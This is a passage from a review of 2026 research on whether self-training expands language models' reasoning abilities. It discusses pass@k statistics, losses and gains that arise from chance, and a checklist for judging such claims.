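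The result does not extend to the ten problems that the base model never solved. Across all runs, the teacher improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Phantom Gains* also states that no self-training run got more than one correct answer in 128 on any of the ten. This conflicts with the paper's table, which lists two self-training improvements on these problems, because the test requires at least two correct answers to count an improvement.

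The study trained small adapters on one model family for three rounds, which is far less training than many of the disputed methods use. Its training problems were also much easier than AIME, so a self-trained model had little chance to practise at that level. Xu and colleagues accept both limits and say their results don't cover methods in which the model writes progressively harder tasks.

### What self-training took away

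A test can only show lost ability on problems that the model could solve to begin with, and AIME had just eight of these. Xu and colleagues therefore measured losses on their 1,163 borderline problems, which the base model solved about half the time.

Training on known answers raised average accuracy on this set from 55.0% to 60.6%. After training, 149 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 106 went from solved to unsolved. With a majority vote, the model gained 145 problems and lost 88. When the researchers evaluated the untrained model as many times as the trained ones, it typically "lost" about eight.

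Most of these losses, 58 of the 106 and 60 of the 88, were larger than 23.4 points, the most that any problem's solve rate moved between two evaluations of the untrained model. The problems were chosen to be borderline, and they come from a public training set that Qwen3 had probably seen, so some of the losses may be of memorized answers.

### Other studies from 2026

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested whether gains from self-training build on one another. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs that transform text, working from two examples of input and output, and then trained on the programs that an exact interpreter had confirmed were correct. In all four training runs, the trained model beat the base model with eight attempts per task but did worse than it with 64. In the one run reported step by step, the gain on easier tasks fell from 6.4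 points in the first round to 2.3 in the second, while the gain on harder tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.9. With more attempts, the base model solved some types of task that had looked impossible for it, so Strozzi warns against treating a rise from zero as evidence of new ability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@k can be just as misleading. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise that score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so cause it to fail other problems. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The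 average therefore fell, which hid the gains.

They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the model could learn only by making wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That increase is better evidence of expansion than the count of newly solved problems, which has to be corrected for luck like any other count. Yuan and colleagues calculated that correction from a formula instead of measuring it. Xu and colleagues found that such a calculation works well for ordinary gains and losses but is slightly too low for the expansion rate, giving 4.4% where they measured 5.8%.

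*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer key adds to self-training, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, started at 31.0%. One round of training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% for one round with known answers. More elaborate self-judged methods reached 44.8%, while training with known answers eventually reached 53.3%. The gap nearly vanished in the 12-billion-parameter version, which reached 52.8% by criticizing and revising its own solutions, against 53.6% with known answers. These are averages, so they don't show whether either kind of training enabled a model to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before.

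*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) comes closer to the case that Xu and colleagues left open. In that study, three copies of a model trained on tasks they wrote themselves, and an interpreter supplied the answers. After three generations of training, the copies solved 67, 83 and 59 of 889 problems on which the base model had scored zero. The first generation is hard to interpret because a score of zero can only rise. The third is more informative. In that generation, the three copies together gained 103 problems and lost 66, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

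Even so, the total could rise in every generation without any single model improving repeatedly. One copy might improve only in the first generation, another only in the second and the last only in the third. *The Frontier Must Grow* acknowledges this and describes a further experiment that requires each line of models to pass every step by itself.

### Checks for a new claim

Most of the following checks cost researchers little, because every training run starts with an untrained model that they can evaluate again.

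- Look for an untrained copy in the same evaluation, tested as often as the trained model. On the 1,163 borderline problems, a simple before-and-after test of the untrained model showed five false losses, and a test with four checkpoints typically showed eight. One repeat is not enough to estimate a small error rate. Even with four evaluations, estimates of the false expansion rate under the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.
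- Find out how many answers the model gave to each problem. "Could not solve" should come with a number of attempts, and a claim based on one answer per problem says very little about which problems changed.
- Check whether answers became longer or shorter. On the borderline problems, the model trained by the teacher appeared to lose 177, more than any other. It had picked up the teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers cut off by the length limit had risen from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%.
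- Ask for at least three training runs. On a common set of 175 problems, majority-vote training lost about half as many problems as it gained in one run, and more than it gained in the other two.
- Consider whether the test is large enough. Xu and colleagues estimated that they needed about 249 changed problems per method to compare losses properly, and a pilot with 112 problems produced 24. A safety test with only ten prompts suggested that self-training had made the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts.
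- Compare the gain with what the same model achieves from known answers or a teacher's solutions. If those don't help either, the test may simply be too hard to show any improvement.
- For a claim that improvement builds on itself, follow each model through every round.
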